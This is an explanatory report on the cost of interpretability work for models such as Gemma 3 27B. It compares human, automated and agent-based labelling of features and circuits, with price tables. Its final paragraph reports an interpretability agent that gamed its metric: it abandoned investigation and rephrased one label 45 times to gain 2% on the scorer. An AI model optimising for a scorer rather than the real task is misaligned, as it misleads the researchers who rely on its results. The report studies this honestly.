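# The economics of interpretability labor as AI models grow larger and more numerous

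## What interpretability work produces and what its costs are made of

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it turns an input into an output. A neural network learns its behavior from data, so its developers design the training process but do not write the rules that the finished system follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms either. Work on those mechanisms can produce a catalogue of a model's internal parts with a short description of each, a diagram of how some of the parts combine to give an answer, a detector that runs on live traffic, or a tested answer to a question such as why a model refused a harmless request. All of this takes labor, which costs money in computing time, fees for using other AI models,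 or salaries. Models keep getting larger, and developers keep releasing new ones, so a team that finishes with one model has to redo at least part of the work on the next.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The running example is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The architecture printout in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) shows a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and 62 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The model's parameters are the numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Multiplying out the dimensions in the printout gives about 27 billion parameters, roughly four fifths of them in the feed-forward parts.

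As a model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at every layer. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed, activations are computed anew for every text. In Gemma 3 27B, each activation contains 5,376 numbers, according to the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. Across the model's 62 layers, that makes 333,312 numbers per token, or about 43 billion for the longest text it accepts, which is about 128,000 tokens.

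None of these numbers has a built-in meaning, because training rewards good predictions of text and doesn't assign a meaning to any position in the list. The obvious unit to try is the neuron, one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Gemma 3 27B has 21,504 neurons per layer and 1,333,248 in all. A neuron gives one number per token, so a researcher can collect the passages where that number is high and look for a common theme. The great advantage of neurons is that they are already part of the model, so nobody has to train anything to find them. But Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't naturally divide into their architectural components, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may be spread over many neurons.

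Whatever unit is chosen, the concepts a network uses may not be the ones a person would look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognized fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, and a small network, similar in style to a language model, that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone who searched the second network for the carrying of digits would have found nothing. This is why so much interpretability work consists of making a guess about a part of the network and then testing it, which adds to the cost.

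### Features, dictionaries, labels and circuits

The commonest way round the trouble with neurons is to learn a better set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active ingredients. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write it in two lines:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The input x is an activation, a list of 5,376 numbers in the running example. The first line turns it into a much longer list, f(x), in which the function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero, leaving only a handful nonzero. The second line adds up the columns of W_dec, each scaled by its entry in f(x), and the result x̂ should be close to x. Each column is a direction in activation space, called a feature. The full set of features for a layer is its dictionary.

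Google DeepMind's public page for *Gemma Scope* describes a feature as a detector that activates when the model recognizes a specific concept. Researchers hope features work this way, and they often seem to, but the two equations don't guarantee it. They require only a good reconstruction from few learned directions. McDougall and colleagues call these directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts they may or may not represent.

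A transcoder is similar to an SAE, which rebuilds the activation it receives, but it learns to produce the output of a layer's feed-forward part from that part's input, again using a few active features. It therefore imitates that part's computation, which helps researchers study circuits, the sets of connected features or neurons that together produce a behavior. For example, a feature for the word "Oakland" in an early layer might feed a later feature for Californian cities, which makes "California" more likely as the next token. Those features and the links between them would be a small circuit. McDougall and colleagues explain that once a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, and the researcher can compute how much one contributed to the other with far fewer confounders.

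Google DeepMind (2025) released dictionaries for the whole Gemma 3 family in December. For the 27B model, they include SAEs at three places in every layer and transcoders for every layer in two widths. The running example uses the wider transcoder set, which has 262,144 features per layer (2^18, written as 256k in the technical paper and 262k on some websites). Across 62 layers, the set has 16,252,928 features, or about twelve for every neuron. Each layer's transcoder has two matrices of 5,376 by 262,144 and a small linear shortcut, so the full set has about 177 billion parameters, six and a half times as many as the model.

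The figure of 16.25 million depends on the chosen width, whereas the 62 layers are a fixed property of Gemma. The narrower public set, at 16,384 features per layer, would give about one million units for the same model, and nobody has shown that either number is the right one. Any cost that scales with the number of features therefore also scales with the width that researchers choose.

A feature is of little use until someone knows what it responds to. A label describes this in a short text, such as "place names", but labels can be imprecise. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards for features, feature 60287 of layer 2 has four labels, all written by small language models: "oakland", "Oak", "words starting with O", and a longer one about proper nouns, particularly place names and well-known characters. They cannot all be right, since a detector for Oakland and a detector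 for proper nouns would behave very differently on most pages of text. Scores that measure how well each label predicts when the feature is active would help in choosing between them, but the page lists none for these four.

### Three sources of labor

The labor of describing a network's parts can come from people, from other models, or from the studied model itself.

A person can label a feature by reading passages that activate it, forming a hypothesis about what they share, and testing it by changing the text or intervening in the model. This is slow, but when done well it is still the standard against which researchers tend to judge the alternatives. Another model can do the same job from a prompt containing the passages, which is how the four labels for feature 60287 were produced. It works quickly and without breaks, but somebody has to decide whether to believe its labels. A third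 option is for the studied model, or a copy of it with extra training, to describe its own activations in words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this with a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. An NLA can work without the dictionary, but it needs its own training run.

Real projects mix the three, and a person still picks the question, writes the prompts and decides when the evidence is good enough.

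### The cost identity

One formula can hold the costs of all these arrangements:

total = M × (D + A + N × (l + s) + Q × i) + T × r

- M is the number of models studied.
- D is the cost of finding the units in one model, chiefly the training of dictionaries.
- A is the cost of training a model to describe activations.
- N is the number of units that receive a label, l the cost of one label and s the cost of its score.
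- Q is the number of investigations per model, and i the cost of one investigation together with its checks. An investigation answers one question about a model's behavior, from first hypothesis to tested finding.
- T is the number of tokens monitored in use, over all models, and r the cost of reading one.

D and A are fixed costs, which a team pays once per model regardless of how much it uses the result. The quantities l, s, i and r are marginal costs, which a team pays again for each additional label, score, question or token. Monitoring is outside the bracket because its cost depends on traffic, so a company with one very popular model may spend more on T × r than a company with twenty obscure ones.

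In most projects, several terms are zero. Labeling neurons incurs no D for training. Training an NLA and reading activations directly incurs A but may incur nothing for N. A probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from activations, needs neither a dictionary nor labels for millions of features, and McDougall and colleagues concede that comprehensive dictionaries remain costly by comparison. Probes belong to a different approach, in which the researcher starts from a human concept and looks for the part of the network that matches it, so the researcher must already know which concept to look for.

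For work that starts from the network, the terms correspond fairly well to the steps of reverse engineering that Sharkey and colleagues set out. Decomposing the network into parts is D, describing the parts is N × l, and validating the descriptions is s plus the checks inside i. They add that when validation fails, researchers must improve either the decomposition or the hypotheses, which means incurring D or l again. The identity covers only one pass, so a budget that applies it without adjustment will be too low wherever the first labels are bad.

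In another respect, the formula overestimates the cost. Multiplying by M assumes that every model is equally expensive and that work on each starts from scratch, but in practice some work carries over. For example, McDougall and colleagues adjusted the dictionaries from the base versions of Gemma 3 for the chat versions instead of training new ones. A stricter formula would add up the costs model by model, and the simple product is best read as the cost for M similar models that share no work.

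### Prices for computing, tokens and people

The terms of the identity arrive in three currencies, and each needs a price in dollars.

Computing is measured in GPU-hours, an hour's use of one of the graphics processors that run most AI work. The reference chip is the Nvidia H100, which had an implied rental price of $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Six weeks earlier, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates, and warned that the two rest on different data. A round $3.00 falls within this range. Newer chips cost more per hour, up to $10.85 for the B300, but also do more work per hour. Rental prices change quickly. The H200's rose 14.7% in the last week of November, while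 The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

Work by other models is usually bought through an API, a paid connection to a model on someone else's computers. Providers charge per million tokens, with one rate for text the model reads (input) and a higher rate for text it writes (output). ModelIndex.ai's *CloudGPU API Pricing* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small and cheap open-weight model, at $0.27 for input and $1.08 for output on November 7. The same table lists the best price elsewhere for that model as $0.006, so calculations that use $0.27 tend to overstate the cost. Some indices, such as Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, combine everything into one blended rate. A blended rate suits interpretability badly because a model that labels features reads a great deal and writes very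 little, so all the calculations use separate input and output rates. For a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, the assumed rates are $5 for input and $25 for output.

Staff time is the least certain of the three. The assumed rate of $150 an hour is $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, divided by 2,000 hours. A doctoral student costs far less, and a senior researcher at a leading AI company can cost several times more. Any result that depends mainly on staff hours therefore rises or falls in proportion to the hourly rate.

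| Unit | Price | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU-hour | $3.00 | Reported rental prices, rounded |
| Small model, per million tokens | $0.27 input, $1.08 output | One provider's list price |
| Frontier model, per million tokens | $5 input, $25 output | Assumed |
| Staff hour | $150 | Assumed |

At these rates, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 50 GPU-hours or about 555 million input tokens for the small model.

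### A first calculation for Gemma 3 27B

Before anyone can label a feature, someone has to run text through the model and record where each feature is active. According to Neuronpedia, its dashboard for a feature in layer 56 is based on 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, or about 122 million tokens. For each token, running the model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and computing the features takes another two for each of the 87 billion parameters in the encoding half of the transcoders. The total for all the text is about 2.8 × 10^19 operations. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would need a little over 19 hours, which costs $58.

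The token count, the dimensions of the model and its transcoders, and the rental price are published figures. The two operations per parameter, the speed of 400 trillion operations a second (around 40% of the chip's rated peak) and the use of the same text for every layer are assumptions. The sum excludes storage, which is not trivial for 16 million features, and the engineer's time. One eight-hour day of that time costs $1,200, about twenty times the computing bill. This pass over the text is a fixed cost and belongs under D, along with the much larger cost of training the transcoders, which Google has already paid for anyone who uses the public set.

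The marginal terms, by contrast, grow with the number of features, N. With N at 16.25 million, each cent spent on labelling and scoring a feature adds about $162,500 to the total. One minute of staff time per feature would add $40.6 million, or 135 years of full-time work. A team can avoid much of this by labelling only the features that turn up in its investigations. Public practice already tends this way. The layer 56 feature has no label, and the "Oakland" feature has extra labels because a visitor to the site asked for them.

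## Human analysis: hours per feature and per circuit

People once did most interpretability work by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. A careful analysis today also tests the initial interpretation, which takes more hours.

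### Interpreting one feature

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows the procedure in detail. Researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a tiny one-layer language model and picked out a feature that responded to Arabic script. They looked at examples from the whole range of activation, because many neurons that seem to have one meaning at their strongest activations respond to unrelated things at lower levels.

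Next they tested the guess on a large body of text. For a string of tokens s they computed

log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s))

which is high when the string is much more likely in Arabic script than in text generally. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% at high activations and 25% at the lowest, so the label fits the feature's strong responses much better than its weak ones. Then they intervened in the model. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding it at its maximum made the model write text that matched the label. They also checked that no single neuron did the same job, and found a close counterpart of the feature in a second model trained from a different random start.

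This was an easy case because a short program can recognize Arabic characters by their known ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Bricken and colleagues concede that a similar test would be hard to define for, say, text about fantasy games, which a person has to read and judge.

To find out whether the typical feature was as clear as the Arabic one, one of the paper's two dozen authors rated a random sample without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. Each rating was out of 14 points: 3 for confidence in the interpretation, 5 for its fit with the strongly activating tokens, 3 for its fit with the effects on the model's output, and 3 for its specificity. The rater scored 412 slices of the activation range, taken from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.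 The gap is large, but we don't know how closely a second rater would have agreed. The researchers say the sample was small because the method is labor intensive. At an assumed five minutes per slice, the ratings would have taken about 34 hours.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran into the same limit in July 2024 when it compared human labels with those of language models. One researcher labeled 35 features of GPT-2, a small, old language model, while the language models labeled 350. Other things being equal, a sample ten times smaller has error bars about three times wider (the square root of ten), which makes a modest difference between human and model labels hard to detect. EleutherAI also notes that people don't always write labels to score well, so a human label that scores below a model's isn't necessarily a worse description.

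### The cost of reading every feature

Neither team gives a time per feature, so any total for Gemma 3 27B depends on an assumed time. At five minutes each, the 16.25 million features of the wider transcoder set would take about 1.35 million hours, or some 680 years of full-time work.

| Time per feature | Hours | Working years | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 271,000 | 135 | $41 million |
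| 5 minutes | 1.35 million | 680 | $203 million |
| 30 minutes | 8.1 million | 4,060 | $1.2 billion |
| 8 hours | 130 million | 65,000 | $19.5 billion |

The number of features is published, but the times, the hourly rate and the 2,000-hour working year are all assumptions. Five minutes is enough to read a page of examples and write a line about them, while the eight-hour row allows time for tests and interventions like those on the Arabic feature.

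At five minutes per feature, analyzing the narrower public set of transcoders would take less time than the wider set, but still 85,000 hours, or 42 working years, and would cost $12.7 million. Analyzing only one layer of the wider set would take eleven working years.

### Reading a circuit

Even a complete and accurate catalogue of labels would not explain how the model arrives at an answer. For that, researchers use an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced an output on one particular prompt. Each node for a feature stands for that feature at one token of the prompt. The link from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

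A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the direct path between the two, with the model's attention patterns held fixed. A large positive weight means that s did a lot to switch t on.

After software computes the graph, a researcher has to interpret it. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the model answers "Austin". The researcher reads the examples for the most influential features, labels them, and groups those with similar roles into what are called supernodes. The links between the groups might suggest that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" likely. This is only a hypothesis, because the graph describes a stand-in built from transcoders, which may not work the way the model does. So the researcher tests it by intervening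 in the model itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

In the same statement, from March 2025, Anthropic said each circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours for a full annotation, and *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) gives about two hours for an experienced reader. Both papers take their figure from work led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, so all three numbers probably reflect one laboratory's estimate of its own speed, and a newcomer may well be slower.

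At $150 an hour, a graph costs $150 to $300 to read. The reading time also provides a rough check on the five minutes per feature assumed for the catalogue. In 15 human-annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, people had grouped about 34 features per graph, which works out to two to four minutes per feature. The true time is probably shorter, since the reader also looks at features that end up in no group. However, a label that only has to make sense on one prompt can be rougher than one for general use.

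### Why longer prompts take longer

The number of nodes grows with the number of tokens, and the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes. If we assume that 100 features are active at each token, which is roughly realistic, a 10-token prompt gives 1,000 nodes and up to 500,000 links. A 1,000-token prompt gives 100,000 nodes and up to 5 billion links. Software prunes the nodes and links with little influence, but many remain. Birardi and Paulo report that a graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller relative of the running example, routinely contains 600 to 5,000 features.

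Nobody reads the whole graph, so the hours need not grow as fast as the graph does. How fast they grow is unknown. A 2025 multi-laboratory review of circuit tracing, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, lists as an open question whether a few token positions dominate the graph of a long text or the computation is spread over many. If a few positions dominate, a person could skip most of the text. Otherwise, reading the circuit behind a long chain of reasoning by hand is infeasible. Anthropic suggested in March 2025 that scaling to thousands of words would require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

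### What later tools changed

The first change was that graphs became easy to make. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, with an interface on Neuronpedia where anyone can generate a graph without setting up their own computers. The 2025 review counts more than 7,000 graphs made on that site. Reading them all at one to two hours each would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours and cost $1 million to $2.1 million, so most probably got a much quicker look. The library is also limited by model size. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, about half the size of Gemma 3 27B.

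Circuits were still slow to interpret in April 2026, when *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) described the work as ad hoc and dependent on extensive analysis by researchers, and proposed a system to trace, group and describe the features automatically. Birardi and Paulo had already tried a rule-based method, which sorts features by how they respond to a handful of related prompts. On the Dallas graph, it placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The human annotation of the same prompt on Neuronpedia is short enough to follow, with 21 features in five groups, but by Birardi and Paulo's measure only 30% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passes through those groups, against 53% for the automatic ones.

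Birardi and Paulo then used both sets of groups to try to change the model's answer for other states to "Austin". The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38, while randomly chosen features never did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because human groups existed only for the Dallas graph, so even the human trials used automatic groups for the other 49 states. The success rate also varied a lot by subject, at 78% for questions about who wrote a book but only 19% for questions about painters' first names.

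Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a small language model sorts the feature descriptions into groups. This cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with around 585 features, compared with $150 to $300 for a person. The method found the middle step (Texas, in the original) in 97 of 100 questions of the Dallas type. On arithmetic, however, the groups were too coarse to show the structure that earlier work had found. The method also ignores each feature's position in the model and the prompt, which a human reader would use.

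In their most interesting test for costs, they annotated 1,000 graphs automatically, had a stronger model rate them for interest, and read only the top ten themselves. Two were worth reporting. Annotating all 1,000 by hand would cost $150,000 to $300,000. The automatic annotation costs about $50, excluding the ratings, and if each of the ten still takes a person one to two hours, the human labor costs $1,500 to $3,000. That is 99% fewer human hours, but human labor still accounts for more than 95% of the remaining cost. It is unknown whether the other 990 graphs held anything of interest.

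### How many people can do the work

Hiring more analysts gets the work done sooner but doesn't reduce its total cost. Publication counts are an indirect measure of how many analysts there are. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) counts 3 Web of Science publications under the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, and attributes the limited interest to the expertise and effort the work requires. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and projects 300 to 500 a year by 2027.

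Assuming each paper takes one person one to three years of full-time work, 100 papers a year correspond to 100 to 300 full-time researchers. This estimate leaves out papers at other venues and companies' unpublished work, so the true number could be considerably higher. A workforce of 100 to 300, doing nothing else, would need two to seven years to label the features of Gemma 3 27B at five minutes each.

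The five-minute catalogue would cost $68 million if doctoral students did the work at an assumed $50 an hour, and $677 million if senior researchers did it at an assumed $500 an hour.

Training programs add people, some of whom become productive quickly. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows program led the release of the circuit-tracing library two months after the company described the method. The work trainees do matters more here than their number. A trainee who spends five minutes labeling each feature can label 24,000 in a year, or 0.15% of the Gemma set, but one who improves a tool saves time for everyone who uses it.

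### Hours per question

A reader groups only a few dozen features per graph, and software can describe the rest, so the cost of human labor no longer depends much on the number of features in the dictionary. In the cost identity, that labor has largely moved from labeling (N × l) to investigations (Q × i).

Answering one question usually takes more than one graph. The 2025 review compares an attribution graph to the trace of a single run of a program, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To find the general method, a researcher has to compare many related prompts. Some graphs will be useless because the researcher can't trace the path through parts of the computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce. The hours spent discovering this also count toward the total.

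If a question takes ten prompts at two hours each (both figures are assumptions), the reading takes 20 hours and costs $3,000, not counting any interventions. A hundred questions about one model cost $300,000, and a new model brings new questions. The 1.35 million hours needed to label every Gemma feature by hand would be enough for almost 68,000 such questions, far more than anyone is likely to ask about one model.

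Better evidence on i would therefore be more useful than another estimate of minutes per feature. In the same review, Nanda and Lindsey propose comparing tools by the time it takes to get from first seeing a new behavior to a correct and tested hypothesis. A tool that only makes labels cheaper might do poorly on that measure, because somebody still has to choose the prompts and design an intervention that could disprove the hypothesis, unless an AI agent takes over the job.

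## Automated labelling: the price of describing one feature

A label that takes a researcher five minutes to write costs $12.50. A language model can write one for a small fraction of a cent, and further calls to a model can test whether the label is any good. A thorough test costs more than fifteen times as much as having the model write the label.

### Collecting text and writing the label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started this line of work at OpenAI with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, and then score its own descriptions. OpenAI released the labels and scores for every neuron. Later pipelines mostly label dictionary features instead, but they still collect text that activates each feature, ask a model what the passages have in common, and score the answer.

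The collection step is the pass over text whose cost for Gemma 3 27B was given earlier. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran EleutherAI's free pipeline, Delphi, on 10 million tokens. This was too little text for rare features. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active and 30% were active no more than 200 times. Neuronpedia's pass uses twelve times as much text, but some features are still very rare. Neuronpedia gives an activation density of 0.000% for a layer 16 feature labelled "CI/CD pipeline" (a system that automatically tests and releases software), which, allowing for rounding, means fewer than about 610 active tokens out of 122 million. Using more text is a cheap remedy, since the computing for the whole pass cost only $58.

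The labeling model then receives some of these passages with the active tokens marked. In one of EleutherAI's examples, the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a good label would be something like "idioms". Paulo and colleagues show the model 40 passages of 32 tokens each. If all of them come from the feature's strongest activations, the label tends to be concise but doesn't fit the weaker ones. Passages from the whole range produce labels that cover more cases but are sometimes too vague to be useful.

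The layout of the prompt also affects the price. Bills and colleagues listed every token with its activation beside it, which is hard to read and uses many tokens. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) found that a more natural layout improved the labels and greatly reduced the computation needed. By 2025, prompts were short enough that the layout made little difference to the price. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports prices of $0.00017 to $0.00021 per label for three layouts with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In each layout, about half or more of the input is fixed instructions and examples.

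### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label is a prediction about when a feature is active, so a model that has only the label can try to make that prediction on new text. In simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used, the scoring model predicts an activation â for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true activations a:

r = cov(a, â) / (σ_a × σ_â)

A perfect label would score 1 and a useless one about 0. OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of the first labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those of humans. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151 for these first labels.

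Simulation is also expensive, because the model has to produce a number for every token. There is a shortcut that gets all the numbers in one pass, but it needs the model's internal probabilities for the tokens of the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models don't reveal. Detection asks an easier question, namely whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, correctly in some passages and wrongly in others, and asks whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers often report both as balanced accuracy:

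BA = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected)

Random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad and ought to lose points because it also matches "bus stop". The label "stop after don't" is too narrow and loses points because it excludes "won't stop". In practice, the broad label often isn't penalized, because the inactive passages are a random sample and few contain the word "stop". EleutherAI acknowledges this weakness and suggests drawing the inactive passages from similar features.

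The cheaper methods, fuzzing and detection, seem to agree with people about as well as simulation does, or better. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted the text in 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

### The July 2024 prices

EleutherAI published a table of prices in July 2024, along with the token counts behind it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models on sale, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Since these prices are per million tokens, multiplying them by the tokens used for one feature gives the cost of a million features directly:

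cost per million features = input tokens × 3 + output tokens × 15

| Step | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Rebuilt cost | EleutherAI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 963 | 30 | $3,339 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing, five examples | 778 | 12 | $2,514 | $2,540 |
| Simulation, five examples | 24,075 | 1,598 | $96,196 | $96,000 |

The rebuilt figures match the published ones closely. However, five examples test a label only weakly, since one that is right on four of them could be excellent or mediocre. EleutherAI used 70 examples per method in its experiments. At five examples per call, that takes 14 calls, which raises the price of detection from $2,540 to about $35,600 per million features. Paulo and colleagues later counted the tokens for 100 examples. Their figures for the same model come to $55,000 per million features for detection, $62,000 for fuzzing,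 and $315,000 for simulation with the shortcut or $2.2 million without it.

In its headline estimate, EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 at $8,500 with Claude or $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the prices in the table, labels alone for 1.5 million features would cost $5,100 with Claude, and labels with one five-example score would cost $8,910. The $8,500 estimate therefore appears to cover labels and one five-example score. With 70 examples, the total would be about $58,000 for one scoring method and $112,000 for both.

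The $200,000 figure is harder to reproduce. Labels plus five-example simulation cost $149,000 at the table's prices, so the larger figure must come from a longer prompt or a more expensive model. Detection still saves money, because it costs about 1/38 as much as simulation when both use five examples.

Paulo and colleagues' later estimate of $200 to label a million features with Llama 3.1 70B looks too low. Each feature requires 40 passages of 32 tokens, or at least 1,280 tokens. Their scoring costs imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens, so labeling a million features would cost at least $435.

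### Paying more for a better label

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, spent far more per unit and got labels that were better than a person's. They labeled all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for $21,125, or $0.046 each. Neurons in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so each one needs two labels. For each label, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini wrote 25 candidates, and a small model trained to simulate neurons picked the best. Each neuron therefore had 50 candidates, which cost less than a tenth of a cent each. About three quarters of the money went on writing the candidates and the rest on 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation.

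On 100 neurons, the chosen labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, against 0.55 for those of a human expert who could see the simulator's score and revise. The expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron, close to the five minutes assumed earlier for the human catalogue. At $150 an hour, that comes to $9 per neuron, about 195 times the automated price. Since the simulator had learned from automated labels, its scores might have been biased toward them, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. The gap narrowed, but the chosen labels still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. Both tests used mostly the strongest activations, so they provide little evidence about weaker ones.

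Extra candidates bring diminishing returns, so the money could instead be spent on revising one label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent, a model that works in steps and uses tools, that does this. It proposes a label, writes passages that should and shouldn't activate the feature, runs them through the studied model, and revises the label up to four times. With GPT-4o mini this cost $0.0061 per feature, compared with $0.0002 for a single attempt. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

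These win rates don't show that a revised label is better than a fresh attempt. Up to four revised labels were compared with one original, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The two stronger models are at about that level, and GPT-4o mini is well below it. The agent may still be worth its price, because choosing the best of five labels is better than taking the only one. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides some better evidence for neurons, reporting that revision raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10.

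### Labeling protocols on Gemma 3 27B

A 2026 post, *Not all features are created equal*, compares protocols on 500 random features from the wider Gemma 3 27B transcoder set, which the running example also uses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote and scored all the labels. Each fuzzing test used ten active and ten inactive passages.

The first protocol was OpenAI's original layout. The second was Neuronpedia's current one, which prompts the labeling model to work through several possible kinds of feature and write down its reasoning. The third, AIR, leaves the choice among these kinds to a much smaller model that measures text similarity. The smaller model compares the active tokens, their neighbors, the wider passages and the words that the feature promotes in the output. The labeling model then receives only the kind of text whose examples are most similar to each other.

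AIR used 9 times fewer tokens than Neuronpedia's protocol and 60 times fewer than OpenAI's. It was also slightly more accurate on average than Neuronpedia's protocol, the better of the other two. The post reports the best of nine versions of AIR, chosen on the same 500 features used to test it, which makes its results look slightly better than they should, but all nine versions outperformed both other protocols. The saving over Neuronpedia's protocol is probably larger in dollars than in tokens, because AIR generates fewer than five tokens per label and output tokens cost several times more than input tokens.

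Single features show where the differences come from. One is active on the slash in "coffee/tea" but not on slashes in general. Neuronpedia's protocol labelled it "or" because the active token was always a slash, and that label scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. AIR passed along a few words of context and produced the label "coffee or tea", which scored 0.9. Both protocols failed on a feature for big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how fast a program runs, because both based their labels only on the letter O.

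Cheaper labels reduce the total cost only slightly. If an ordinary label takes 1,000 input tokens (an assumption), the input for all 16.25 million features costs about $4,400 at $0.27 per million tokens. Cutting that by a factor of nine saves about $3,900, which is small next to the cost of thorough scoring.

### An agent, the standard pipeline and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne first hand-checked 50 of Delphi's labels for features of Gemma 2 2B, and 19 failed at least one of their criteria for a correct and readable label. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word, two were false, and three were unclear or too long.

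They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write its own test passages, and turn a feature up or down to see how the model's output changed. Human experts in interpretability wrote labels for the same features with Neuronpedia's tools. On the 27 features that all three labeled, the average scores in percent were:

| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
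|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The embedding score measures whether the label is closer in meaning to active passages than to inactive ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages. When the same scores are compared, the experts are 14 to 16 points behind on the average score and 23 to 27 points behind on detection. With only 27 features, the difference between the agent and Delphi is too small to mean much, and each method had the best label for 13 features. However, the agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature for the same result.

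Some of the experts' labels scored badly on detection even though they were accurate. One feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The expert's label listed all three phrases and scored 59%, while Delphi's less complete label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. For another feature, the expert correctly wrote that it predicts a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's, which described the input, scored 85.5%.

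The agent also optimized its labels for the scorer. On one feature, it tested four theories, then stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times seeking a 2% gain. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.
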